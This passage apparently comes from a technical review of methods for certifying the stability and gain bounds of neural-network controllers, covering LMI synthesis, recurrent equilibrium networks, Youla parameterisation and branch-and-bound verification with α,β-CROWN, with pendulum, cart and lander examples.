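A second theorem bounds the peak of the error ‖y − ŷ‖. It requires a storage function V that satisfies dV/dt ≤ ‖r‖² + ‖x̂‖² and ‖y − ŷ‖² ≤ σ²V at every state. If V starts at 0, the error at any time is at most σ times the square root of the integral of ‖r‖² + ‖x̂‖² up to that time.

The inequality's size does not depend on the number of neurons, because the inequality contains the Jacobian instead of the network. But it must hold for every Jacobian that can occur, and the paper does not describe how the computation covers them all. The theory also applies only to smooth activations, which excludes max(0, v), and it does not account for sampling and delay, as Zenati and Aouf acknowledge.

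They report γ = 0.040 for a robot arm with 13 tanh neurons. The numbers printed in the paper do not support this. They put the derivative of the network's torque with respect to the arm's angle at 11.21 at the origin, while the arm's own restoring torque has a slope of only −10. The error then obeys

$$\ddot\zeta_\theta=-2\dot\zeta_\theta+1.21\,\zeta_\theta+\dots,$$

which grows like e^{0.49t}, and such a system has no finite gain. Either a printed number or the bound must be wrong.

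The larger case is a Mars lander with Apollo-style guidance, whose controller has three layers of 40 neurons. The reported bounds are 10%, 20% and 16% for the three position coordinates and 1% to 2.5% for the velocities. In 100 simulated descents, the lander started more than 8 km from its target in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, and missed by at most 170 m in the first direction and 460 m in the second.

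The simulations are encouraging, but the certificate has a gap because air drag grows with the square of the speed, so no sector bound on it can hold at all speeds. Zenati and Aouf read their sector off a plot and don't establish an invariant set that keeps the lander within the plotted range. The plots of the arm also treat γ as a bound on the error at each instant, when it bounds only the square root of the integral of the squared error. An error of one radian lasting a hundredth of a second gives, on its own, a value of only 0.1. The peak bound σ would limit the error at each instant, but neither case study gives a value for it.

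### How loose the constraints are

A small change to the one-neuron loop shows how much sectors can lose. Split the neuron in two:

$$x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k-1.8\,w_k+w'_k+d_k,\qquad w_k=w'_k=\tanh(x_k).$$

The controller is the same function as before, but the sector constraints treat w and w′ as unrelated, so on |x| ≤ 1.9 they allow w = 0.5x together with w′ = x. This gives x_{k+1} = 1.3x_k, so the constraints can no longer certify the controller. Trained networks contain many neurons with similar inputs whose effects partly cancel. The loss of precision accumulates over the layers because the intervals for the next layer also ignore the cancellation.

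The slope constraint fixes this example. It holds for two neurons with the same activation function as well as for two points on one curve. Since v = v′ here, it reduces to −(w − w′)² ≥ 0, which forces w = w′. With a large enough multiplier on this constraint, the LMI again certifies every gain above 5. If two neurons have similar but unequal inputs, the constraint keeps their outputs similar. A layer of 32 neurons has 496 pairs, each with its own multiplier.

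Tighter constraints still leave some looseness. Junnarkar and colleagues used branch and bound, which works with the actual activations, to certify regions up to 78 times larger than those they certified with an LMI derived for comparison.

### How the LMI grows

With sectors alone, the LMI has one row for each state, neuron and disturbance, and the unknowns are the entries of P and one multiplier per neuron. The off-by-one constraint costs more, because its filter adds one state per neuron and P must cover them all. Standard interior-point solvers repeatedly solve a dense system of equations with one row and one column per unknown. For a plant with four states, the sizes are as follows:

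| Neurons | Unknowns, sectors only | Unknowns with off-by-one | Memory for the latter's equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 | 242 | 0.5 MB |
| 64 | 74 | 2,474 | 49 MB |
| 256 | 266 | 34,442 | 9.5 GB |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 506,510 | 2.1 TB |

With sector constraints alone, the limit is computing time rather than memory. If the solver ignores the structure of the equations, the work to set them up grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of neurons, so doubling the network makes this take about 16 times as long. With the off-by-one constraint on every neuron, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons and the solution time with the sixth power, so doubling the network multiplies the solution time by 64.

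Feedforward networks do have structure that a solver can use. A sector constraint involves only a neuron and the layer before it, and only the last layer acts on the plant. In the big matrix, each layer therefore interacts only with its neighbours, apart from the link between the last layer and the state. A matrix with this pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, each covering the state and two neighbouring layers. For ten layers of 100 neurons and four states, nine matrices with 204 rows replace one with 1,004. The work of factorising a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so the smaller matrices reduce this work by a factor of about 13 without weakening the certificate.

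Slope constraints fit into these blocks if they relate neurons of the same layer, but not if they relate distant layers. An off-by-one constraint with a full P doesn't fit either, because P then links every neuron to every other. Forcing most entries of P to zero restores the sparsity but loses some of the region gained by adding the constraint.

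## Training controllers under a dissipativity constraint

If the LMI for a finished network has no solution, the engineer learns little about how to change the weights. The alternative is to train the network under the constraint that a storage function exists, so the optimiser must find the weights and the storage function together.

### Two unknowns that multiply each other

Take a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with the controller u = Kx and V = xᵀPx. Without a disturbance, V falls everywhere except at rest when

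$$(A+BK)^\top P+P(A+BK)\prec0,$$

where ≺ 0 means negative definite. For a known K this is linear in P. If K is unknown too, the condition contains the product PBK, and its solutions no longer form a convex set. For the plant dx/dt = u with two states, consider

$$K_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&4\\0&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\4&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12(K_1+K_2)=\begin{bmatrix}-1&2\\2&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

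Both controllers stabilise the plant, but under their average the state grows like eᵗ. On the straight line from K₁ to K₂, the loop becomes unstable after 7% of the distance, so a small training step can leave the set of stabilising controllers even when it is in the direction of another stabilising controller.

A change of variables removes the product. Put Z = P⁻¹ and L = KZ, and multiply the condition by Z from both sides:

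$$AZ+ZA^\top+BL+L^\top B^\top\prec0,\qquad Z\succ0 .$$

This is an LMI in Z and L, and K = LZ⁻¹ recovers the controller. In the example, K₁ has the certificate Z₁ = diag(8, 1) and K₂ has Z₂ = diag(1, 8). Averaging the two Z matrices and the two L matrices, instead of K₁ and K₂, and then computing K = LZ⁻¹ gives a controller with −1 on the diagonal and 4/9 off it, which is stable.

### The change of variables for a recurrent network

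In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler do the same for a RINN that sees only the measurement y:

$$\dot x_k=A_kx_k+B_ww+B_yy,\quad v=C_vx_k+D_ww+D_yy,\quad u=C_ux_k+D_{uw}w+D_{uy}y,\quad w=\phi(v).$$

Their plant is a linear system connected to a block that contains its nonlinear or uncertain parts, and IQCs describe this block. The dissipation condition now contains two kinds of product, one of which comes from multiplying C_v, D_w and D_y by the activations' multipliers Λ. Since Λ is diagonal and invertible, one can treat ΛD_w and ΛD_y as the unknowns and divide by Λ afterwards.

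The storage matrix P also multiplies the controller's matrices. Here they use a substitution that Carsten Scherer and colleagues introduced for linear controllers in 1997. Give the controller as many states as the plant, and divide P and its inverse into blocks:

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}Y&N\\N^\top&\star\end{bmatrix},\qquad P^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}Z&M\\M^\top&\star\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the condition from both sides by a matrix made of Z and M leaves only certain combinations of the old unknowns. One of them is YB_uD_{uw} + NB_w, where B_u is the plant's input matrix. With each combination as a new unknown, the condition is an LMI, to which they add

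$$\begin{bmatrix}Z&I\\I&Y\end{bmatrix}\succ0 .$$

To get the controller back, one factorises I − ZY into MNᵀ and solves for the controller's matrices in turn.

They prove that, after the substitution, the LMI has a solution exactly when some RINN with this number of states has a quadratic certificate with positive definite P and Λ. The supply rate and the description of the plant's uncertainty must be fixed in advance, because a free multiplier on the uncertainty would again multiply the unknown controller. The exception is γ² in the gain supply rate, which a solver can minimise because it enters linearly.

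As in the stability-margin test, the sector [0, 1] includes neurons that always return zero, so any certificate for the RINN also covers its linear part alone, with the same P and supply rate. The neurons therefore cannot lower the smallest certifiable gain, and their purpose is to raise the reward.

### A training step and two projections

The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights from θ to θ′, without regard to the constraint.
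2. A solver looks for P and Λ that certify θ′. If it finds them, θ′ stands and the next round begins.
3. If it finds none, the procedure translates θ′ into the new variables, using the latest P and Λ, and computes the nearest point that satisfies the LMI.
4. It takes P and Λ from that point, holds them fixed, and computes the certified weights nearest to θ′.

Step 4 is needed because two controllers that are close in the new variables may have very different weights. With P and Λ fixed, the condition is an LMI in the weights themselves. Suppose a training step produces the unstable average of K₁ and K₂, and P is the identity. The nearest certified matrix has −1.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are −3 and 0, so V no longer rises, but it stays constant in one direction. A projection always ends on the boundary of the certified set unless the engineer builds a margin into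 the LMI.

Step 3 solves two problems. The first finds the shortest distance, and the second lets the distance exceed that minimum by, for example, 10% to keep I − ZY well away from a singular matrix. Without this allowance, recovering the controller can amplify rounding errors. Training directly in the new variables gave results that varied more between runs, and the reward sometimes dropped suddenly.

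### The pendulum and the flexible rod

The pendulum in this paper has no torque limit, and the controller, a RINN with two states and 16 tanh neurons, measures only the angle. The reward for each of 201 steps is −u²/200, which penalises effort regardless of the angle. An episode ends early, without penalty, if the rod turns more than half a revolution from upright or exceeds 8 rad/s. Two networks without the constraint learned to output zero and let the rod fall. The certified RINN could not do this, but in three training runs its mean penalty fell to about a tenth of the penalty for a linear controller with the same guarantee, and close to that of the unconstrained RINN. It took longer than the linear controller to bring the rod upright.

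The certificate proves that V never rises, but because the supply rate is zero, it does not prove that the rod comes to rest. A supply rate of −ε‖e‖², with the angle and speed as the output e, would fit the same LMI and prove convergence. The proof also places sin θ in the sector [0, 1], which is correct only for |θ| ≤ π, so it covers only trajectories that start in a sublevel set of V inside that range. The paper does not compute such a set, so it is unclear whether the proof covers all training episodes, which start as far as 108 degrees from upright.

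The second plant is the cart with the flexible rod from the stability-margin experiment. Training again uses the bending rod and the certificate a rigid model, this time with an uncertain block Δ of gain at most 0.1. For every such Δ, the certificate bounds the gain from a disturbance force to the cart's position and speed by 0.99. If G_r(s) is the rigid model's transfer function, the certified set consists of

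$$G_r(s)+\frac{1}{s}\,\Delta(s),\qquad\|\Delta\|\le0.1 .$$

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler chose 0.1 so that this set would include the flexible rod. But with the masses and damping printed in the paper, the difference between the two models is equivalent to a Δ that peaks at about 0.11 at the rod's resonance, which puts the rod just outside the set. This assumes that the mass m_r, which the paper leaves undefined, is the mass at the tip. Repeating the synthesis with a bound of 0.11 would bring the rod into the set, provided the LMI still has a solution.

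The reward at each of the 2,000 steps is exp(−‖x‖²) + exp(−u²), so the maximum total is 4,000. A controller that always outputs zero gets 2,000 from the second term alone. The certified RINN earned nearly as much as the unconstrained RINN and far more than the linear controller with the same guarantee. In a simulated run, the certified RINN used less force than the linear controller and brought the cart to rest in a similar time. The two unconstrained networks scored highest, but they do not stabilise the cart.

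The small difference between the constrained and unconstrained networks does not measure how much performance is lost to the guarantee in either experiment, because the unconstrained networks fail at the actual task. The comparison with the linear controller is sounder, because it has the same certificate as the constrained network. In that comparison, the neurons make a large difference to the reward.

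On the pendulum, increasing the number of neurons beyond 8 raised the mean cost, as a fraction of the largest possible cost, from 0.00 to 0.05 with 16 neurons and 0.27 with 32. The paper attributes this to unstable training. Projecting only every fifth step made little difference, but projecting every twentieth step raised the cost from 0.02 to 0.23.

A variant that needs less computation replaces the projections with a penalty subtracted from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the largest positive eigenvalue of the matrix that should be negative semidefinite, and P and Λ become trainable parameters, so training solves no LMIs. Training may end with an uncertified controller, but if the final weights pass the check, the certificate is as valid as any other. On the pendulum, this worked about as well as projection. On the cart, penalty coefficients large enough to produce a certificate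 kept the controller near its linear starting point, and its reward was about a quarter of the projected RINN's. Smaller coefficients gave higher rewards, but the resulting controllers failed the check.

### Networks that satisfy the constraint for every parameter value

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, construct a family of networks that are certified for every value of the trainable parameters, so training needs no projection. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the same form as a RINN, but in discrete time and with biases. The basic guarantee is contraction, which means that two copies of the network given the same input approach each other exponentially, wherever they start.

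They first write the network in an implicit form,

$$Ex^{+}=Fx+\mathcal Bw+\dots,\qquad \Lambda v=\mathcal Cx+\mathcal Dw+\dots,\qquad w=\phi(v),$$

where the dots stand for inputs and biases. The extra matrices E and Λ add no new networks, but they make the condition for contraction linear in all unknowns at once:

$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-\mathcal P&-\mathcal C^\top&F^\top\\-\mathcal C&2\Lambda-\mathcal D-\mathcal D^\top&\mathcal B^\top\\F&\mathcal B&\mathcal P\end{bmatrix}\succ0 .$$

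Training under this LMI would again require a solver. One can instead construct a positive definite matrix and obtain the network's parameters from its blocks. For any square matrix X and small ε > 0, H = XᵀX + εI is positive definite, so we set the matrix in the LMI equal to H. The bottom row of blocks then gives F, 𝓑 and 𝒫, and the middle block on the left gives −𝓒. The diagonal of the centre block is 2Λ, and the entries below it are those of −𝓓. E is half the sum of the top left block and 𝒫, plus any antisymmetric matrix.

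With one state and one neuron, for example,

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&-1\\1&0&3\end{bmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=\begin{bmatrix}2&2&3\\2&5&-1\\3&-1&10\end{bmatrix}.$$

Ignoring ε, this gives 𝒫 = 10, F = 3, 𝓑 = −1, 𝓒 = −2, Λ = 2.5 and E = (2 + 10)/2 = 6. After division by E and Λ the network is

$$x^{+}=0.5\,x-\tfrac16\,\phi(-0.8\,x+\dots)+\dots$$

Since the slope of φ is between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the distance between two copies by a factor between 0.5 and 0.63. Any other X would also have given a contracting network. For the linear part, this is because H is positive definite, so F² is less than the product of the two corner entries. E is the average of those entries, which is at least the square root of their product, so |F/E| < 1.

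A prescribed incremental gain γ needs one more term. If the input does not act directly on the output,

$$H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I+\frac1\gamma\bigl(G_1G_1^\top+G_2G_2^\top\bigr),$$

where G₁ contains the weights through which the input enters and G₂ those through which the output leaves. These weights are free parameters as well. Revay and colleagues give similar formulas for incremental passivity and other quadratic supply rates. As *Control-Oriented System Identification* notes, the construction also ensures a unique state trajectory for every input and initial state.

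Ordinary gradient descent can now train X. The following table compares the work per training step at the sizes of the pendulum experiment and of a REN experiment described below. The counts are for plants with as many states as the controller and leave out constant factors.

| Operation | Order of growth | 2 states, 16 neurons | 40 states, 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a certificate | (n² + q)²(n + q)² | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹² |
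| Each projection | (n + q)⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Computing XᵀX | (2n + q)³ | 8.0 × 10³ | 2.0 × 10⁸ |

Here n is the number of states and q is the number of neurons. At a trillion operations per second, the larger case takes about a second for the check, seven hours for a projection and a fraction of a millisecond for XᵀX. Projection takes much longer than the check because all the weights between neurons are unknowns of its LMI, while the check's only unknowns are P and one multiplier per neuron.

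The family contains all stable linear systems, all feedforward networks and every set of contracting recurrent networks known before 2021. It leaves out contracting networks whose proof of contraction needs more than a quadratic function of the difference or more than one multiplier per neuron. A tight gain bound also limits how well a network can fit data. On vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet, the prediction error was 16.2% with no prescribed gain bound, 17.2% with a bound of 100, 20.1% with a bound of 40 and 30.0% with a bound of 10.

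### From a stable network to a stable loop

A contracting network is stable by itself, but connecting it to a plant can still create an unstable loop. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d and a simple base controller u = −0.7x + v already stabilises it, so that

$$x^{+}=0.5\,x+v+d .$$

A network 𝒬 is meant to improve on the base controller through v. If it acts on the state, v = 𝒬(x), its gain must be less than 0.5 for the small-gain theorem to apply, because the gain from v to x is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

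There is a better input for the network. Run a model x̂⁺ = 0.5x̂ + v alongside the plant and let the network act only on the difference x̃ = x − x̂. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$\tilde x^{+}=0.5\,\tilde x+d .$$

The correction v has dropped out, so the network's output does not affect its input. With no feedback around the network, any contracting 𝒬 is safe, however large its gain. Control engineers call this the Youla parameterisation. For a linear plant, letting 𝒬 range over all stable linear systems produces every stabilising linear controller. If the sensors do not measure the whole state, an observer (a model corrected by the measurements) replaces x̂, and 𝒬 acts on the difference between measured and predicted output.

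If the model is wrong, the feedback returns. Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, treat linear plants with uncertain parameters. Let the true factor be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3 while the model keeps 1.2. In the worst case, a factor of 1.3, the gain from v to x̃ is

$$\frac{0.1}{(1-0.6)(1-0.5)}=0.5 .$$

By the incremental small-gain theorem, every 𝒬 with an incremental gain below 2 keeps the loop contracting for the whole range. If 𝒬 acted on x directly, the limit would be 0.4. A REN can meet such a limit by construction.

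A nonlinear 𝒬 is useful even for a linear plant. Revay and colleagues used one to keep a control signal within ±5 under step disturbances of up to ±10. A linear controller responds in proportion to the disturbance, so meeting the limit for large disturbances makes it sluggish against small ones. The network responded strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones. They drew a network with 50 states and 500 neurons at random from the contracting family and trained only its output weights. Because 𝒬 does not affect its own input, the plant's response is linear in these weights, and the training problem is convex. The stability guarantee holds for all disturbances, but training imposed the limit on the control signal only for sampled ones.

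Wang and Manchester test their method on a linearised cart with a pendulum whose mass ranges from 0.2 to 2 kg. They compare a REN with 40 states and 500 neurons with three standard recurrent networks that have about the same number of parameters, each used as 𝒬. After 250 passes of training, the REN's cost was 0.55% above that of the best linear controller for each known mass. The costs of an LSTM (long short-term memory network) and a plain recurrent network were 7.72% and 9.31% above the same baseline, and a plain recurrent network with unbounded activations became unstable during training. The constrained network performed best, but the constraint may not explain the difference, because the networks also differ in architecture and the comparison includes no REN without the gain bound.

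The guarantee holds only for the linear model. Some simulated runs start with the pendulum 2 radians from upright, below the horizontal, where the linear equations no longer approximate a real pendulum's motion.

### Nonlinear plants

The projection method works for a nonlinear plant if a quadratic constraint describes the nonlinearity, as it does for the sine term in the pendulum model. It needs no base controller, although a linear controller with the same guarantee must exist. It guarantees ordinary dissipativity, whereas the Youla method guarantees contraction.

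*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the Youla route to nonlinear plants. The user supplies a stabilising base controller and an observer, both with incremental guarantees. If the sensors measure the whole state without noise, the observer can predict the next state x⁺ = f(x, u) + d from the measured one. The difference between measurement and prediction, called the surprise, is then exactly d, so 𝒬 again has no influence on its input. If 𝒬 is contracting and has a finite incremental gain, the closed loop also has both properties.

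When the plant is nonlinear and its state is not fully measured, the prediction starts from an estimate x̂. The prediction error f(x, u) − f(x̂, u) depends on the plant's state and hence on earlier outputs of 𝒬. Without disturbances, the estimate converges and this feedback vanishes. Persistent disturbances sustain it, and Barbara and colleagues show that the loop may then lose contraction. The loop still responds to known inputs, such as a reference signal, in a contracting way, and its response to unknown disturbances stays bounded. Under further conditions, a sufficiently small incremental gain of 𝒬 restores full contraction.

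For certain classes of nonlinear plants, they also prove the converse, that every contracting closed loop with a finite incremental gain comes from some 𝒬. For those classes, the architecture does not exclude any controller that produces such a loop, although restricting 𝒬 to a REN of finite size may. In their experiments, Youla-REN policies kept the loop stable under rewards that do not encourage stability, like the effort-only reward under which the unconstrained networks let the pendulum fall.

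For the pendulum with unlimited torque, a base controller is easy to find. With the friction of 0.1 Nm·s/rad from the first pendulum model, the torque −θ − 0.1ω keeps the slope of the net restoring torque between 0.26 and 1.74 Nm/rad. With this much damping, a single quadratic function of the difference between two trajectories is enough to prove contraction. With the torque limit of 0.75 Nm, the motor saturates when the rod is at rest and leaning more than 0.75 radians. Gravity then drives neighbouring trajectories apart, and no quadratic function can be used to prove contraction there.

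## Neural storage functions checked by branch and bound

The sublevel sets of a quadratic storage function are ellipsoids, but the largest region that a controller with limited torque can keep safe may have a different shape. A neural network can represent storage functions with many other shapes. The dissipation inequality then contains V(F(x, d)), the storage network applied to the output of the plant and the controller, which an LMI can handle only with loose constraints on every neuron. Training can make the inequality hold at many sample points, but a separate program, the verifier, is needed to prove that it also holds between them.

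### Searching for violations

Write the margin in the dissipation inequality as

$$m(x,d)=V(x)+s\bigl(d,H(x,d)\bigr)-V\bigl(F(x,d)\bigr).$$

A certificate is valid only if m ≥ 0 for every state in the region and every allowed disturbance. The training program draws random pairs (x, d) and adjusts the weights of V to reduce the total amount by which m falls below zero. It usually trains the controller at the same time. Random pairs can miss violations in small parts of the region, so a second program searches for them by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from many random pairs, moves each in the direction that lowers m, and projects it back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. Pairs with m < 0 are counterexamples, and the program adds them to the training data. Once PGD finds no more of them, the verifier tries to prove that m ≥ 0 on the whole region. Computer scientists call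 this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

Early versions used a slow exact solver to find counterexamples in every training round. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used PGD instead, which is faster, and ran the verifier only after training. Training on these counterexamples produced verifiable controllers for systems as complex as a planar quadrotor. However, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and longer searches often still found counterexamples even after prolonged training.

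According to *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), training the controller and Lyapunov function together from random weights often fails to converge. The paper's procedure first trains the controller to copy a linear one, then fits the Lyapunov function to this controller, and finally trains both together.

### Bounding a network on an interval

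Most of this work uses a verifier called α,β-CROWN, and a small example shows how it operates. Take the one-neuron loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) without disturbance, replace tanh with a straight line that levels off at 1, and consider only x ≥ 0. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the loop and a simple candidate for V are

$$x^{+}=0.4\,x+0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad V(x)=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

We want to prove that m(x) = V(x) − V(x⁺) is positive for all x from 0.5 to 3. Its true minimum is 0.3, at x = 0.5.

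Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. V(x) is at least 0.5 and V(x⁺) is at most 3.6, so m ≥ −3.1. This bound is useless because it doesn't account for both terms growing with x.

Linear bounds preserve this connection. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\in[0,1].$$

Here x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 2, so ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.8(x − 0.5) and x⁺ ≤ 1.04x − 0.32. The input of the next ReLU, x⁺ − 2, lies between −1.8 and 0.8. The same rule then gives V(x⁺) ≤ 1.36x − 0.48. Together with V(x) ≥ x + α(x − 2), this yields

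$$m(x)\;\ge\;(\alpha-0.36)\,x-2\alpha+0.48 .$$

The slope α is free, and α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes automatically. The best choice, α = 0.36, gives m ≥ −0.24. This bound is much tighter but still not a proof.

The verifier therefore splits the interval at its midpoint, 1.75. On the left half, x − 2 and x⁺ − 2 are both negative, so two of the three ReLUs are zero and the bound becomes m ≥ 0.12x + 0.24 ≥ 0.3. On the right half, x − 1 is positive, so ReLU(x − 1) equals x − 1, and with α = 0.84 the bound is m ≥ 0.24. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. Splitting an interval and bounding the function on each piece is called branch and bound. If the interval had started at zero, no amount of splitting would have produced a positive bound, because m(0) = 0.

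*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The program works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation with linear bounds until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The minimum of such a function over a box lies at a corner. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Linear bounds also exist for sines, products and tanh, so the program can use the plant's equations directly, without sector constraints. If the bound on a box is inconclusive, the program splits the box along either its longest side or the side along which the linear bound varies most. Halving every side of a box once gives 4 boxes in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

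The region to certify is a sublevel set, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Yang and colleagues solve this for Lyapunov functions by choosing a box 𝓑 and requiring, at every x in it,

$$\bigl(V(x^{+})\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x^{+}\in\mathcal B\bigr)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho,\qquad 0<\kappa<1 .$$

States with V(x) ≥ ρ satisfy the formula automatically. "A > 0 or B > 0" is the same as max(A, B) > 0, and "and" becomes a minimum, so the formula becomes one more function to bound. Once the formula is verified on 𝓑, the states in 𝓑 with V < ρ form a forward-invariant set from which every trajectory converges.

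Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box, then certified the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. For the two-dimensional plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u, with u = −x, V = ‖x‖² and the box [−1, 1]², that approach certifies a disc of area π, while the condition above certifies the whole square, of area 4. On the quadrotor, the method worked only with the condition above. Under the earlier condition, PGD always found counterexamples during training, so there was nothing to verify.

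### Solvers for logical formulas

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. To prove that V decreases, an engineer uses the solver to look for a state at which it does not. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the proof is complete. The usual choice for nonlinear plants is dReal, which also works through boxes. It runs only on ordinary processors, and because it uses interval bounds like the −3.1 above, it needs many more boxes. Mixed-integer programming, another option, represents both branches of each ReLU exactly but requires a piecewise linear approximation of the plant.

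Li and colleagues timed dReal and α,β-CROWN on six control problems with two states each. α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds per problem. dReal took from 114 seconds to almost 11 hours, which is 30 to 10,000 times as long, although some of this difference is due to the GPU. On a cart-pole problem with four states, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier group's verification code had skipped parts of the box for an aircraft model with six states. The corrected code could not verify the aircraft model's controller.

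### A storage function for the pendulum

Junnarkar and colleagues apply the loop of training and verification to the dissipation inequality, for the pendulum with a torque limit of 0.75 Nm and disturbances up to 0.075 Nm. Their storage function is a quadratic multiplied by a bounded network factor:

$$V(x)=x^\top Px\;\bigl[1+a\tanh\bigl(\psi(x)-\psi(0)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad P=\varepsilon I+R^\top R .$$

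Training adjusts the matrix R and the network ψ, which has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. With a = 0.5, the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. V is therefore zero at the origin and positive everywhere else for any weights, so the verifier does not have to check V ≥ 0. The set V ≤ ρ always contains the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ ρ/1.5 and lies inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 2ρ, which is √3 times as wide. The network can shape the set's boundary freely between these two ellipsoids.

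The verifier checks two conditions for all x with V(x) ≤ ρ and all disturbances with ‖d‖ ≤ 0.075:

$$V(F(x,d))\le\rho,\qquad V(F(x,d))-V(x)\le\gamma^2\|d\|^2-\|e\|^2 .$$

The first condition makes the sublevel set forward-invariant. The second, the performance condition, gives the gain bound but does not imply invariance. With γ = 100 and the largest disturbance, the supply is 56.25 − ‖e‖², so the performance condition allows V to rise at any state where ‖e‖ < 7.5.

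Training starts from a RINN with eight neurons. This controller and the first P come from an LMI synthesis that did not include the torque limit. The initial box allows angles up to 3 radians, speeds up to 9 rad/s and internal states up to 4. In each round, PGD estimates the smallest value of V on the surface of the box, and this estimate becomes ρ.

The training loss is the sum of three penalties. The first two are for violations at random points and at the worst points PGD has found so far. With these alone, the easiest way to reduce the loss might be to shrink the region. To prevent this, the third penalty pushes the region to grow by adding to the loss for each of 1,024 anchor states that lies outside the current sublevel set. The anchors are in a band around the edge of the initially verified region.

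After PGD finds no violation for a set number of rounds, the program enlarges the box. It simulates trajectories that start outside the box, keeps those that reach the upright position, and draws a new box around them. Training ends when the box stops growing.

The last step uses bisection to find the largest ρ that α,β-CROWN can verify. For each candidate value, PGD first does a quick search for a counterexample. If it finds none, α,β-CROWN checks invariance and then performance. A success raises the lower end of the search interval, and a failure lowers the upper end.

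### Two pendulum experiments

The first experiment certifies a gain of at most 100 from the disturbance to the angle and speed. The second has no external disturbance, but the torque on the rod may differ from the motor's intended torque by up to 25%, and this error can change at every step. Its supply rate is zero, so V must never rise. The verifier treats the unknown error as one more coordinate of the box.

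Areas are in rad·rad/s and times, including training, in minutes:

| Controller | Storage function | Verifier | Area, gain | Time | Area, motor error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial quadratic | LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Initial | Initial quadratic | α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Initial | Trained | α,β-CROWN | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Trained | Trained | α,β-CROWN | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

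Most of the headline 78-fold improvement comes from replacing quadratic constraints with branch and bound. The first two rows use the same controller and storage function and differ only in the verifier, and the certified area for the gain bound grows by a factor of 51. Training the controller and the storage function together multiplies the area by a further 1.52, compared with 1.32 for training the storage function alone. In the second experiment, the better verifier contributes a factor of 7.6 and training contributes 1.35.

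The torque limit shows why the constraints are so conservative. If the controller sometimes commands twice the available torque, the sector for the motor is [0.5, 1]. This sector includes a motor that delivers only half of every command, even small ones, so the LMI must also hold for that motor. α,β-CROWN uses the actual saturation curve, on which the motor delivers small commands in full.

The factor of 51 probably overstates how weak LMIs are in general. The LMI baseline kept the P from the initial synthesis, which ignored the torque limit, and searched only for the largest ρ, the multipliers and the best local sectors. Searching for a new P as well might have enlarged the area of 0.16. The LMI baseline took only two seconds.

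For the trained controller, PGD finds no violation up to an area of 13.1, and branch and bound with α,β-CROWN certifies 12.5. A perfect verifier could therefore certify at most about 5% more area with the same V.

The smaller areas in the second experiment make physical sense, because a motor that loses a quarter of its torque delivers at most 0.56 Nm, which can hold the rod only up to 50 degrees from upright. The limit in the first experiment is 67 degrees.

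All areas are projections of a four-dimensional region onto two dimensions, angle and speed. An angle and speed count as certified if the region contains them together with some internal state of the controller. To use the whole area, an engineer must therefore start the controller in the right internal state for each angle and speed. Junnarkar and colleagues do not report the area for a controller whose internal state starts at zero.

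### What the pendulum certificate proves

The gain bound still allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5 under the largest disturbance. A disc of that radius in the plane of angle and speed has an area of 177, which is 14 times the certified area. The motor could not catch a rod moving that fast. If the rod passes the upright position at more than about 6 rad/s and the disturbance keeps pushing it onwards, it swings past 67 degrees despite full braking torque and falls.

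Invariance therefore provides the useful bound while the disturbance lasts, and the performance condition brings the rod back towards upright once it ends.

A much smaller γ would make the gain bound informative as well. With the spring-and-damper controller at k = 1 Nm/rad, the ratio of the rod's resting angle to the constant disturbance is only 3.7, though that controller has no torque limit. The experiments do not include a smaller γ, so we do not know how quickly the certified area would shrink.

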